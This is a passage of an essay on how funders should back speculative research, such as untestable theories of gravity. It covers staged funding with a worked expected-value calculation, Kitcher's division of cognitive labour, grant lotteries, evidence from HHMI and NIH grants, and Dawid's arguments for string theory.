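Polanyi's evidence includes a British attempt to coordinate research. In 1945 the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. A year later the Society sent universities its reports and singled out seven recommendations. One was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, the professor of physical chemistry there. He took the episode as proof that no central authority can improve on scientists' own choices, but it seems to show only that universities ignored one vague list.

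Other attempts to direct research have gone better. Fuller (2020), in *Blue-sky research rarely casts the most light*, points out that the US government set the aims of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and that practical concerns guided Louis Pasteur's basic research. He also credits private foundations and company laboratories such as Bell Labs with driving many of the twentieth century's main breakthroughs. A reader commented under the article that earlier curiosity-driven work had made the Manhattan Project possible. Both points can be true, since a government can direct scientists towards a goal only once someone knows enough to set it. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

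Scientists who judge one another's work can also protect a dominant school. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but he writes that "these risks have to be taken" to keep out cranks. His first requirement for a contribution is that it be plausible given current knowledge. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. Other physicists could find no fault with the experiments but ignored them, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. Theorists in a field without experiments could presumably ignore a rival theory even more easily. Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop the kind of rival theory that Polanyi's requirement might exclude, so a funder cannot fully follow both.

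One remedy is to have many funders. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* argues that scientific progress depends on funders with different priorities, tolerance for risk and time horizons. Theorists rejected by a government agency could then apply to a foundation. But this helps only if the foundation asks different people for advice. Polanyi thought the number of funders did not matter as long as they all followed scientific opinion. By the same reasoning, ten foundations that consult the same senior physicists could entrench a dominant theory as firmly as one. A funder who wants rival theories probably has to reserve money for them and find some reviewers outside the dominant school. Some of that money will go to theories that deserved to be ignored.

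## The case for a mixed portfolio, with a worked calculation

A funder who backs unpopular theories can lose less on the bad ones by paying in stages and stopping when a theory does poorly. Staged funding is central to the third position, which considers testability when awarding and reviewing grants but doesn't require it for an award. The gravity theorists could win a grant if their theory would matter enough, but they would have to show progress at agreed dates to keep receiving money.

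Unlike a gate, this approach takes account of how much is at stake. People who prefer a gate can reply that it is harder to get around, since reviewers who like a theory can always decide that its importance outweighs its lack of a test. Checkpoints are supposed to catch such mistakes later, so the approach depends heavily on how well they work.

### When is a checkpoint worth having?

Suppose a research programme costs $40 million and has a 5% chance of a payoff worth $1 billion. Otherwise it produces nothing. The expected payoff is $50 million, so a funder who pays the full cost at the start has an expected gain of $10 million.

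Now suppose the funder can spend 10 on early work and the other 30 only if the programme passes a test. Call a programme good if it would eventually produce the payoff. If 80% of good programmes pass and 20% of bad ones do, there is a 4% chance that the programme is good and passes and a 19% chance that it is bad and passes, so the funder continues 23% of the time. Expected spending is 10 + 0.23 × 30 = 16.9 and the expected payoff is 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, so the expected net gain is 23.1. That is more than twice the value of funding the programme outright. The funder misses a fifth of the good programmes but saves more by ending most of the bad ones early.

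If only 30% of good programmes pass the test, while 20% of bad ones still pass, the expected payoff drops to 15 and expected spending hardly changes, at 16.15. The funder loses 1.15 on average and would have done better to fund the programme outright. With the other numbers unchanged, the test beats outright funding only if more than about 53% of good programmes pass it.

The harm comes from acting on a poor test's result. A programme that fails the weaker test still has a 4.4% chance of being good, so spending the remaining 30 has an expected payoff of 44, and a funder who knew this would carry on. After a failure on the better test, the chance is only 1.3% and the expected payoff is 13, so the funder should stop. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because the funder learned something first. It is 13.1 for the better test and zero for the weaker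 one, because a well-informed funder would ignore its result. But an agency that has publicly promised to end failing programmes may find it hard to ignore a failure.

In *Lectio Praecursoria*, a lecture that opened a doctoral examination at Aalto University in Finland, Vilkkumaa (2014) suggests that a funder that can afford, say, four projects out of ten should re-examine those whose estimated value is very uncertain and close to the cut-off. Learning more about a project that is almost sure to be funded or rejected will rarely change the decision.

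The lecture also explains that winning projects tend to disappoint because funders choose the projects with the highest estimates, and a high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Vilkkumaa's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, moving less reliable estimates further. In the worked example, if the true chance of success were 4% instead of 5%, outright funding would only break even, but the programme with the better checkpoint would still be worth about 15.

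This correction puts speculative theory at a disadvantage, because it moves a very uncertain estimate so far towards the average that the project can look mediocre at best. Yet the rare projects of exceptional value are often the ones nobody could judge beforehand. Vilkkumaa's example is Mario Capecchi's work on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Hardly anyone believed in it in the early 1980s, but it won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

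### When the payoff is forty years away

So far, the calculation has counted the payoff in full no matter when it arrives. Economists usually discount later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 2% a year, a payoff of 1,000 in forty years is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.02⁴⁰, or about 453 today. The table assumes that the funder spends the money and sees the result of any test near the start.

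| How the funder pays | Value with an immediate payoff | Value with a payoff in forty years, discounted at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Outright | 10 | −17.4 |
| In stages, if 80% of good programmes pass | 23.1 | 1.2 |
| In stages, if 30% of good programmes pass | −1.15 | −9.4 |

The delay makes outright funding a clear loss, and the programme is worth starting only with the better checkpoint. Small changes in the rate greatly affect the result over forty years. Outright funding is worthwhile at any rate below about 0.6%, and funding with the better checkpoint is worthwhile below about 2.2%.

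People disagree about the rate partly because they discount for different reasons. One is that the money could be invested instead. If a foundation invested the 40 at 2% a year, it would have about 88 after forty years, compared with an expected payoff of 50 from the research. Economists also argue that people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra dollar will help them less than it would help someone today. This argument depends on a forecast of economic growth, and it fits some kinds of research better than others, since a cure for a disease would not obviously matter less to richer patients.

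The most disputed reason is pure impatience, which means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. Many philosophers and some economists object that people's welfare matters no less because they were born later. Others reply that people prefer benefits sooner, and that without any impatience the present generation might have to make enormous sacrifices for later ones. Scientists cannot settle this dispute for a funder because it is not about the research.

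### Starting many programmes and stopping most

A good checkpoint also frees money for other programmes. With 400 to spend, the funder in the example could pay for ten programmes outright and would have a 40% chance of at least one success. With the better checkpoint, each programme costs 16.9 on average, so the funder could start about 23 and raise the chance to 61%. This assumes that 23 equally promising programmes exist and that they succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on the same unproven assumption, funding more of them would raise the chance of a success by less.

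Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), in *Fostering breakthrough technologies*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. A funder who wants as many exceptional projects as possible should start many and later abandon a high proportion of them, but one who wants the highest expected value from the whole portfolio should start fewer and give them long-term funding. The two aims coincide in the worked example because a programme that misses the big payoff produces nothing. In their model, ordinary projects are valuable too, and the funder loses some of that value by paying for evaluations and unfinished work.

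The two aims conflict most when first evaluations are very uncertain but soon become more accurate. The battery laboratory might be such a case, since nobody knows whether the coating will work but a year of experiments would reveal a lot. Evaluations of the gravity theorists' work could stay inaccurate for decades, leaving the funder little evidence for choosing which theories to stop funding.

Stopping projects early could also change who applies. Theorists who expect to have nothing to show for six years will probably avoid a funder who stops most projects after two. Parkkali's 2024 thesis, *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, which extends the 2015 model, cites earlier research suggesting that very short or uncertain funding makes researchers avoid risk and lose motivation. Schweiger and colleagues mention a life-sciences study in which programmes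 that rewarded long-term success led to more breakthroughs than short grants with fixed deliverables. In the worked example, if enough good applicants stay away, the chance that a programme is good will fall below 5%. Below about 3.3%, the funder does worse with the better checkpoint than by funding the original applicants outright.

Parkkali also describes a study of ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research, which found that the power to cut, extend or end a project was especially valuable when the project was doing badly. But engineers can often see within a year or two that a device is not working, while theorists usually have no such signal. So the advice to start many projects and stop most of them seems sound for research that shows its quality early. For slower work, a funder would have to promise several years of support before the first checkpoint and accept that it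 could start fewer programmes.

### Why a field should not put everyone on the favourite

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) explains why it can be a mistake for a funder to give all the money to the approach that looks most likely to succeed. Kitcher imagines a group of chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so all of them use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the group would have done better if some had chosen the less promising method.

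In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people using it, p is the highest chance it could reach with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly it responds to effort. Each extra person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up. Suppose there are ten chemists, p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and k is 0.3 for both. If all ten use X-rays, their chance of finding the structure is 57%. If six use X-rays and four build models, it is 71%. All ten should use X-rays only if the highest possible chance for models is below about 4%.

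Scientists may spread themselves across methods without a funder's help. Kitcher shows that people who want a prize can do better as a group than people who care only about following the best method, because having more rivals on the crowded method gives some chemists a reason to switch. With the numbers above, prize-seekers would settle at eight on X-rays and two on models, with a 68% chance of success. But some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, so a lone chemist gains nothing by switching to one. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group might solve this problem. A grant large enough to pay for a group could presumably do the same.

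Kitcher also gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists continued to develop the theory anyway, and he thinks it was better for geology that they did.

In the molecule example, though, everyone can recognise the right structure once somebody finds it. If gravity theorists found the right theory next year, their colleagues might not know for forty years. Kitcher's argument still gives a reason to support more than one theory of gravity, since the favourite may be wrong. But the field can't get the full benefit until someone can tell which theory is correct.

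### How far ahead should researchers go?

Kitcher's chemists choose between two ways of answering one question, while *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) considers which questions researchers should ask. It places all possible questions on a line, with similar questions close together. The answers vary randomly along the line, but neighbouring answers tend to be alike, so people can guess an unknown answer from the nearest known ones, much as biologists predict a protein's structure from the structures of similar proteins. Suppose the uncertainty of a guess (its variance) rises by 1 for each step beyond the last known answer, so that it is 2 after two steps. A guess midway between known answers four steps apart is also two steps from the nearest known answer, but its variance is only 1 because there is evidence on both sides.

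In this model, a question's novelty is its distance from existing knowledge, and output is the chance that a researcher finds the answer. A discovery is valuable because it improves guesses about the questions around it. The immediate benefit is greatest at a middle distance, because an answer very close to a known one adds little and one very far away is too isolated to help much. When researchers go beyond everything already known, output falls as novelty rises. But inside a narrow gap between known answers, output rises with novelty, because a more novel question is worth more and still fairly easy to study, so researchers put more effort into it.

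Carnehl and Schneider call a question a moonshot if it is more novel than its immediate benefit would justify. A moonshot can still be worth funding because later researchers can work on the questions between it and what was already known, where they are more likely to find answers. They find that this makes up for the short-term loss if the funder is patient and research costs are neither very low nor very high. They also find that the funder must reward researchers for discoveries, because paying their costs is not enough to make them attempt moonshots.

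This argument for speculative theory is weaker than it may seem. Later researchers can build on discoveries in the model because those discoveries are known answers. An untested theory of gravity would be a guess, and could mislead those researchers if it was wrong. A funder would also struggle to reward the gravity theorists for a discovery that nobody could confirm until they had retired.

### Lotteries and what reviewers cannot see

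In practice, researchers need funding to pursue a novel question. Avin simulated a funding agency in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. Each square on a map represents a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height represents how significant its results would be. Grants last from two to seven years, and about one application in five succeeds. The simulated reviewers can judge only projects within two squares of earlier work. Avin based this limit on a study in which proposals scored much worse once more than 70% of their key terms were new to the literature.

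Over fifty simulated years, a lottery produced much more significant research than reviewers did on large maps (at least 10,000 squares). The reviewers kept funding projects near earlier ones and missed better projects far away. Avin also tried giving half the money to the best projects that reviewers could judge and the other half, by lottery, to projects they could not judge. This did better than review alone even when reviewers could see four or five squares. But the simulation assumes that all scientists are equally able and that every project delivers its full value. A real lottery would sometimes pay for false theories or for people who could not do the work, so the simulation probably overstates how well lotteries perform. Avin warns against basing policy directly on one simplified model.

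Agencies that use lotteries generally combine them with review. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which reviewers reject proposals below a minimum standard and the agency draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the cut-off, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

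Reviewers often have the most trouble judging proposals near the cut-off. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of NIH grants in which reviewers' scores identified the best 2% but barely predicted which of the others in the top 20% would do well. NIH's cut-off usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%.

But uncertainty alone does not justify a lottery. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who could assign probabilities to everything would never need one, because some fixed choice would always have at least as high an expected value. Lotteries make more sense for a funder who cannot assign probabilities and wants to limit the damage in the worst case. Suppose there is money for only one of two proposals and reviewers can't tell which is better. Whichever one the funder chooses might be the worse, but a coin toss gives the better proposal an even chance of being funded.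 Funders are likely to be in this position often when they consider theories that nobody can test for decades.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany compared jury selection with a lottery in its "Experiment!" programme for risky research. From 2017, a jury picked its favourite proposals, and the foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the proposals the jury considered fundable. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects in each group produced publications. A foundation official concluded that the lottery had not lowered quality, but the number of projects that publish something is a crude measure of quality and would not reveal a rare breakthrough.

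Lotteries also affect who applies. In 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants among applicants who passed a quality threshold. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because it did not yet know how the research would turn out. More applications mean more work for reviewers, unless the lottery comes first. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that drawing lots before review costs 68% less than a conventional single round of review.

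The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme comes closer to testing whether lotteries help unconventional research. It gives small grants for up to two years, hides applicants' names from reviewers and draws lots among the proposals they approve. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found that under the lottery an applicant's past citations mattered less and signs of novelty mattered more. Results varied more widely than those of the fund's ordinary grants, and about a fifth of grant holders said their original approach failed. The fund had told applicants that failure was acceptable, so the lottery may not explain all of these differences. Because the grants lasted two years at most, a theorist who needed ten would have had to find most of the money elsewhere.

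Even a funder who awards grants by lottery has to set a minimum standard for entry. If reviewers reject every theory that nobody can test in practice, the lottery will not help the gravity theorists, because their proposals will never be entered.

### How much of each?

One objection to "hold a portfolio" is that it doesn't specify what to fund. A foundation has a mixed portfolio whether it spends 1% or 60% of its budget on speculative theory.

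The models do not supply the missing number. In Kitcher's example the best split depends on k, which measures how quickly the methods respond to effort. If k is 1, five of the ten chemists should use X-rays, and if k is 0.1, eight should. Nobody could measure k before the work began. Avin divided the money equally when setting up the simulation, but did not show that this was the best division. Carnehl and Schneider say under what conditions moonshots are worthwhile, but a funder would still have to decide how patient to be. For Vilkkumaa and colleagues, the right policy depends on whether the funder most wants breakthroughs or a high total value, a choice the funder cannot make by calculation.

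But the models rule out some choices. A field with several live approaches should not abandon all but the favourite unless the others are nearly hopeless or there are too few people to pursue more than one properly. A funder should also avoid spreading money so thinly that no group is large enough to make progress, and it should not end programmes for failing a test that most good programmes would fail.

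A funder can then use its judgement to set a share of the budget for speculative theory, announce it, and revise it every few years. Even a rough share helps, because reviewers then compare theories of gravity with one another rather than with battery coatings. Parkkali notes that agencies usually score proposals one at a time and fund the highest-scoring ones first until the money runs out, which tends to favour safe projects.

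Some of the numbers in the calculation, including the size of the payoff and the chance of getting it, will always be guesses. Funders have a better chance of estimating how many good programmes would pass an early test, because they can check how research that eventually succeeded was doing after two or three years. With the costs and payoff used here, if only about half of those successes looked good by then, the funder would do as well without the test.

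## Do early results predict later value? Evidence from grants

Mario Capecchi's work on altering genes, mentioned earlier, suggests that the value of an early check depends on when it happens. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use the story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce their study of how funders' rules affect risk-taking. In 1980 Capecchi asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, the gene work, but he put almost all his effort into it. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Reviewers had misjudged the idea when there were no data but judged it correctly four years later. If NIH had demanded results after two years, Capecchi might have had too little to show.

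One case cannot show how often this happens. Economists and other researchers have looked for a pattern in thousands of grants and millions of papers, mostly in biomedicine and mostly by counting citations.

### Longer grants at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of American biomedical research, chooses people and lets them change direction, whereas NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a particular project. In the 1990s HHMI appointed most new investigators for five years and reviewed them leniently the first time. Of those that Azoulay and colleagues studied, 15.5% lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second. Investigators' recent publications made no clear difference to the first decision but did affect the second. Anyone HHMI dropped received two more years of funding.

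Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The prizes were small, so the winners relied mainly on NIH. Because the HHMI investigators already had stronger records, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from publications, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They left out 49 people who had no comparable scientist in the other group. They gave each prize-winner a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance of appointment, so a winner with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

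By this method, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also had 35% more flops, papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks.

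For three years after the appointments, the investigators and the weighted prize-winners had similar output, and the prize-winners may have produced slightly more highly cited papers. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who set a checkpoint at three years would have concluded that the longer grants made no difference.

### Did the funding cause the difference?

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, doubts the 96% figure. Even before their appointments, the investigators had on average 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize-winners. Weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the data, and HHMI's judges also assessed each candidate's plans in detail. The economists' model accounted for only about 16% of the variation in who was successful. If the judges could recognise promise that publication counts didn't reflect, the people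 they chose might have done better under any funder.

Ricón compares this to choosing investment managers by their returns over the past five years. Some will have been skilful and others lucky, and the lucky ones will probably do worse afterwards. The prize-winners whose records resembled those of HHMI investigators may have included more people who had been lucky.

A simpler, unweighted before-and-after comparison gives an increase in top papers of about 43%. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher estimate because the investigators had been unusually productive just before HHMI chose them, which casts doubt on the simpler method's assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Talent alone does not easily explain the extra flops, but people who publish more papers will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. The judges may also have chosen people who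 already liked taking risks.

The delay is some evidence that the funding itself mattered, since scientists who were simply better should have pulled ahead sooner. Long, flexible grants likely helped these scientists, but probably by less than 96%. The contrast with NIH grants may also be smaller today. Azoulay and colleagues described the typical R01 as lasting three years, based on grants going back decades, but Ricón found that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less.

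NIH has tried something similar in its Pioneer Award, which gives a few scientists up to five years of flexible funding. Ricón examined an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which experts rated their papers well above those of similar scientists with R01 grants. But the same money spread over randomly chosen R01s would have paid for about twice as many papers, which in most cases would have had more citations in total. A funder who wants a few exceptional papers might still prefer the Pioneer Award, although here too the winners had somewhat stronger records than the losing finalists.

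### Papers that nobody noticed for years

Some papers take much longer than five years to attract attention. A sleeping beauty is a paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly start citing. In his main search for sleeping beauties in physics, van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, looked for papers that averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. About 1.04 million papers met the first condition, and 389 of them, or about one in 2,700, also met the second. Only seven reached an average of 20 citations a year.

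One paper van Raan described was a 1994 theoretical study of flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms by Takeda and Shiraishi, who worked for the Japanese telephone company NTT. Few people cited it for almost 15 years, until researchers studying graphene, a similar sheet made of carbon, took an interest.

*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found that about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years became highly cited in the next five. The chance of this falls quickly the longer a paper goes with few or no citations. In recent data, the number of these "sleeping beauties" is roughly proportional to s⁻³, where s is the length of that initial period, so there are about an eighth as many after ten years as after five.

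Inventors sometimes notice sleeping beauties before scientists do. Patents cited 12.6% of the medical papers that slept for five years and 18.9% of those that slept for ten. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, found that US patents had cited only 4% of all biomedical papers. Part of that gap is expected because sleeping beauties are by definition papers that eventually did well. The studies also used different patent databases. But almost half of the five-year sleepers cited by patents had a patent citation while still asleep, and that share rose to between 70% and 80% by the early 2000s. Van Raan judged more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering to be oriented towards applications.

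A funder who looked only at academic citations would therefore have missed some early signs of usefulness. Still, these studies give little reason to keep funding neglected research in the hope that others will eventually use it, because almost all neglected papers stay neglected. A published paper also remains available without further funding, so Takeda and Shiraishi's paper did not need 15 years of grants before others could use it.

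### Short citation counts and novel research

Sleeping beauties are extreme cases, but a milder delay seems to be common among novel papers. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured the novelty of research articles from 2001 in every field by the journals each one cited. They counted any pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together as a new combination, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields.

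To measure distance, they looked at how often recent papers had cited each of the two journals alongside other journals. Suppose papers cited journal A with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and cited journal B with the same three journals 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity between A and B is

(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) ≈ 0.81,

where 34 and 49 are the sums of the squares of each journal's counts. The first paper to cite A and B together would get 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 points for novelty. If A and B had no such neighbours in common, it would get a full point. A paper's novelty is the total for all its new combinations.

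One of their examples is a 2001 paper by Peter Klein, then an HHMI investigator, and his colleagues. It showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells, and led to many studies of the drug as a possible cancer treatment. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine were new.

Wang and colleagues found that citation counts varied more among highly novel papers than among other papers. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely when only the first couple of years were counted. According to their VoxEU summary, highly novel papers had a clear advantage from the fourth year after publication, while moderately novel papers had one only when the count covered at least nine years. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* adds that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18%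 lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to its recent papers.

The extra citations came mainly from other fields. Novel papers were no more likely than others to be highly cited in their own field. A funder who asks only specialists in a novel project's own field how it is going may therefore undervalue it, even after several years.

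This evidence, like the HHMI study, suggests that two or three years is too soon to review unusual research. It also shows that recognition can be slow even when testing is quick. Klein and his colleagues reported their idea and a series of experiments in the same paper, so a funder who required testability could easily have supported them and then lost interest because nobody was citing the result.

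### Can reviewers tell which projects will succeed?

Reviewers can judge a proposal before the research has produced any citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* describes a large test of their judgement from 2015. Two economists examined more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH had funded since 1980. Each application had a score from 0 (best) to 100, which ranked it against others reviewed by the same committee. Among applicants with similar records, grants that scored ten points worse led on average to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents.

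Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. They would correctly rank a grant from the more-cited half above one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

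Both results can be right, because reviewers may be correct on average and still tell a funder little about any one grant. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra point on the score went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference went with about 96 fewer. But predictions for individual grants were typically off by around 600 citations. Luck would largely cancel out across a thousand grants, so better scores would bring a clear gain in citations, but luck would probably hide that gain across only three.

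Unlike Fang and colleagues, the economists included grants with scores worse than 40, and it is easier to tell a strong proposal from a weak one than to rank two strong ones. They also compared grants from the same year, while Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year.

A large agency therefore has good reason to use reviewers' scores, but a small foundation choosing among three excellent proposals should not trust them much. If NIH had used the scores to choose half of the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, it would have picked only 58% of the more-cited half. In the earlier worked calculation, a checkpoint no more accurate than that would do worse than funding the whole programme at the start. Neither study of NIH grants included rejected applications, so they cannot show how many good ideas NIH turned away.

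### Do reviewers penalise risk?

Reviewers might do well on average and still be too hard on unusual proposals. *Choose Your Moments* points out that agencies typically average reviewers' scores, although novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If three reviewers give a novel proposal 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, it averages 7 and loses to a proposal that all three rate 7.5. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

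Renewals are a better guide to how checkpoints work, because reviewers then have several years of results. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, measured the riskiness of NIH grants in four ways: whether they led to extreme outcomes, whether they disrupted earlier research, how far the investigators had moved from their own previous work, and how much they stood out from others in their field. On all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the gap was largest for new investigators. Some of these projects had presumably failed, so ending them may have been sensible. But researchers can change direction or stand out from their field without failing, and a funder who wants them to take risks should worry if doing so makes renewal less likely.

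### Drugs that drew on low-ranked grants

New medicines matter more to most people than citations do. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* describes a 2025 study in which Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat examined what might have happened if NIH's budget had been 40% smaller, roughly the cut the Trump administration had proposed. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team used reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007. They then searched for links between those grants and the patents on 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

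Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) reports that 40 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged NIH support, and 14 of these acknowledged a low-ranked grant. Many more drugs were linked indirectly, through citations. Patents on 331 drugs cited at least one paper that NIH had helped to fund, and patents on 286, just over half of all the drugs in the study, cited a paper from a low-ranked grant. These 286 include the leukaemia drug Gleevec and, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may*, the HIV drugs Truvada and Emtriva.

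If reviewers' scores were unrelated to whether a grant led to a drug, one might expect about 40% of the direct links to involve the bottom 40% of grants. The actual share was 35% (14 of 40). Forty drugs are too few to settle the matter, but there is no sign here that reviewers could reliably pick out the grants that would lead to drugs.

The indirect links are weaker evidence, because a patent can cite a paper the inventors didn't need. The economists also counted drugs for which at least a quarter of the patent citations were to research from low-ranked grants, and found 65, or 11.7%. Even these drugs might have appeared without NIH if someone else had paid for the research. The counts also don't show what else the government could have achieved with the money.

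The study may also have missed important connections. It left out vaccines and gene therapies, and it could not follow a chain of discoveries back more than one step. For example, Good Science Project notes that the patents for the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR do not cite the 1992 research by Francisco Mojica that led to it. Theory is probably especially easy to miss, because several experiments usually come between a theory and a product.

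### What citations leave out

Most of these studies use citations to measure value, but citations are only a proxy for it. Ke compared how often patents and other papers cited the same biomedical research. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, and few papers were near the top of both. More than 6,000 papers were cited by patents but not by other papers. Patent citations may be a poor measure of value too, but a funder who used only one of the two counts would overlook many papers that rank highly on the other.

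The evidence also comes mostly from biomedicine. Sampat explains in *Taking Stock* that economists favour this field because NIH keeps detailed records of its grants, and because researchers can link papers to patents and patents to approved drugs. Physics has no equivalent of a drug approval, and a theorist's work may never appear in a patent. The finding that unusual research often needs four or five years to show its value might not hold in physics.

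None of these studies compares testable research with theory that nobody can yet test. Most of the biomedical scientists could run experiments within a few years, and the delay was usually in recognition or practical use. If good work took four or five years to stand out even under those conditions, a funder should probably give the gravity theorists at least that long before a first review. But the studies don't show what to look for at that review.

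## String theory and evidence without experiments

The gravity theorists would have no experimental results at their first review. The philosopher Richard Dawid, whose arguments were discussed at the Munich conference, thinks a funder could still learn something about how likely their theory was to be right. His main example is string theory, which addresses the same problem as theirs.

### What string theory proposes

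Quantum field theory describes particles and every force except gravity, and Einstein's general relativity describes gravity. Both work extremely well, but physicists have not managed to combine them. String theorists suggest that particles are really tiny vibrating strings. Each pattern of vibration would look from a distance like a different particle, much as a violin string can sound different notes. One pattern has the properties that physicists expect of a particle that carries gravity, so string theorists do not have to add gravity separately. The mathematics works only if space has extra dimensions, usually six or seven, which theorists assume are curled up too tightly for anyone to notice.

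In most versions of string theory, the strings are so small that detecting one would take about a million billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. In the recent essay *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid concedes that nobody can expect a test in the foreseeable future and that decades of intense work have not produced anything close to a complete theory. The theory's extra dimensions could also curl up in an enormous number of ways, each giving a universe with different particles, so when an experiment rules out one version, there are usually others left.

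Some physicists have tried to identify a particle that no version of string theory could produce. One recent paper conjectures that a certain kind of particle fits that description, so finding it would refute string theory as physicists now understand it. Peter Woit ridicules the idea in a blog post, *This Week's Hype, etc*. He recalls an earlier claim that no version could have fewer than three dimensions, which stood until someone found one that did. If nobody ever finds the particle, that will hardly make string theory more likely.

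### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives three arguments for trusting a theory based on how the research has gone instead of on what the theory predicts. The no-alternatives argument is that physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. The argument from unexpected connections is that the theory turned out to explain things its inventors were not trying to explain. For string theory, one of these is the entropy of black holes, which measures how many internal arrangements a black hole could have. The third argument is that if earlier theories with the same kinds of support usually passed their tests once experimenters could run them, a new one probably will too.

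Dawid treats all three as signs that few possible theories could work, which would make it more likely that physicists already have the right one. By "right" he means that the theory would agree with every possible observation within some range, such as all collisions up to a given energy. He excludes a theory's beauty and the gut feelings of famous physicists, because nobody can measure them or show by observation that they correlate with success. He accepts that physicists have never conclusively established a theory without experiments and does not expect them to.

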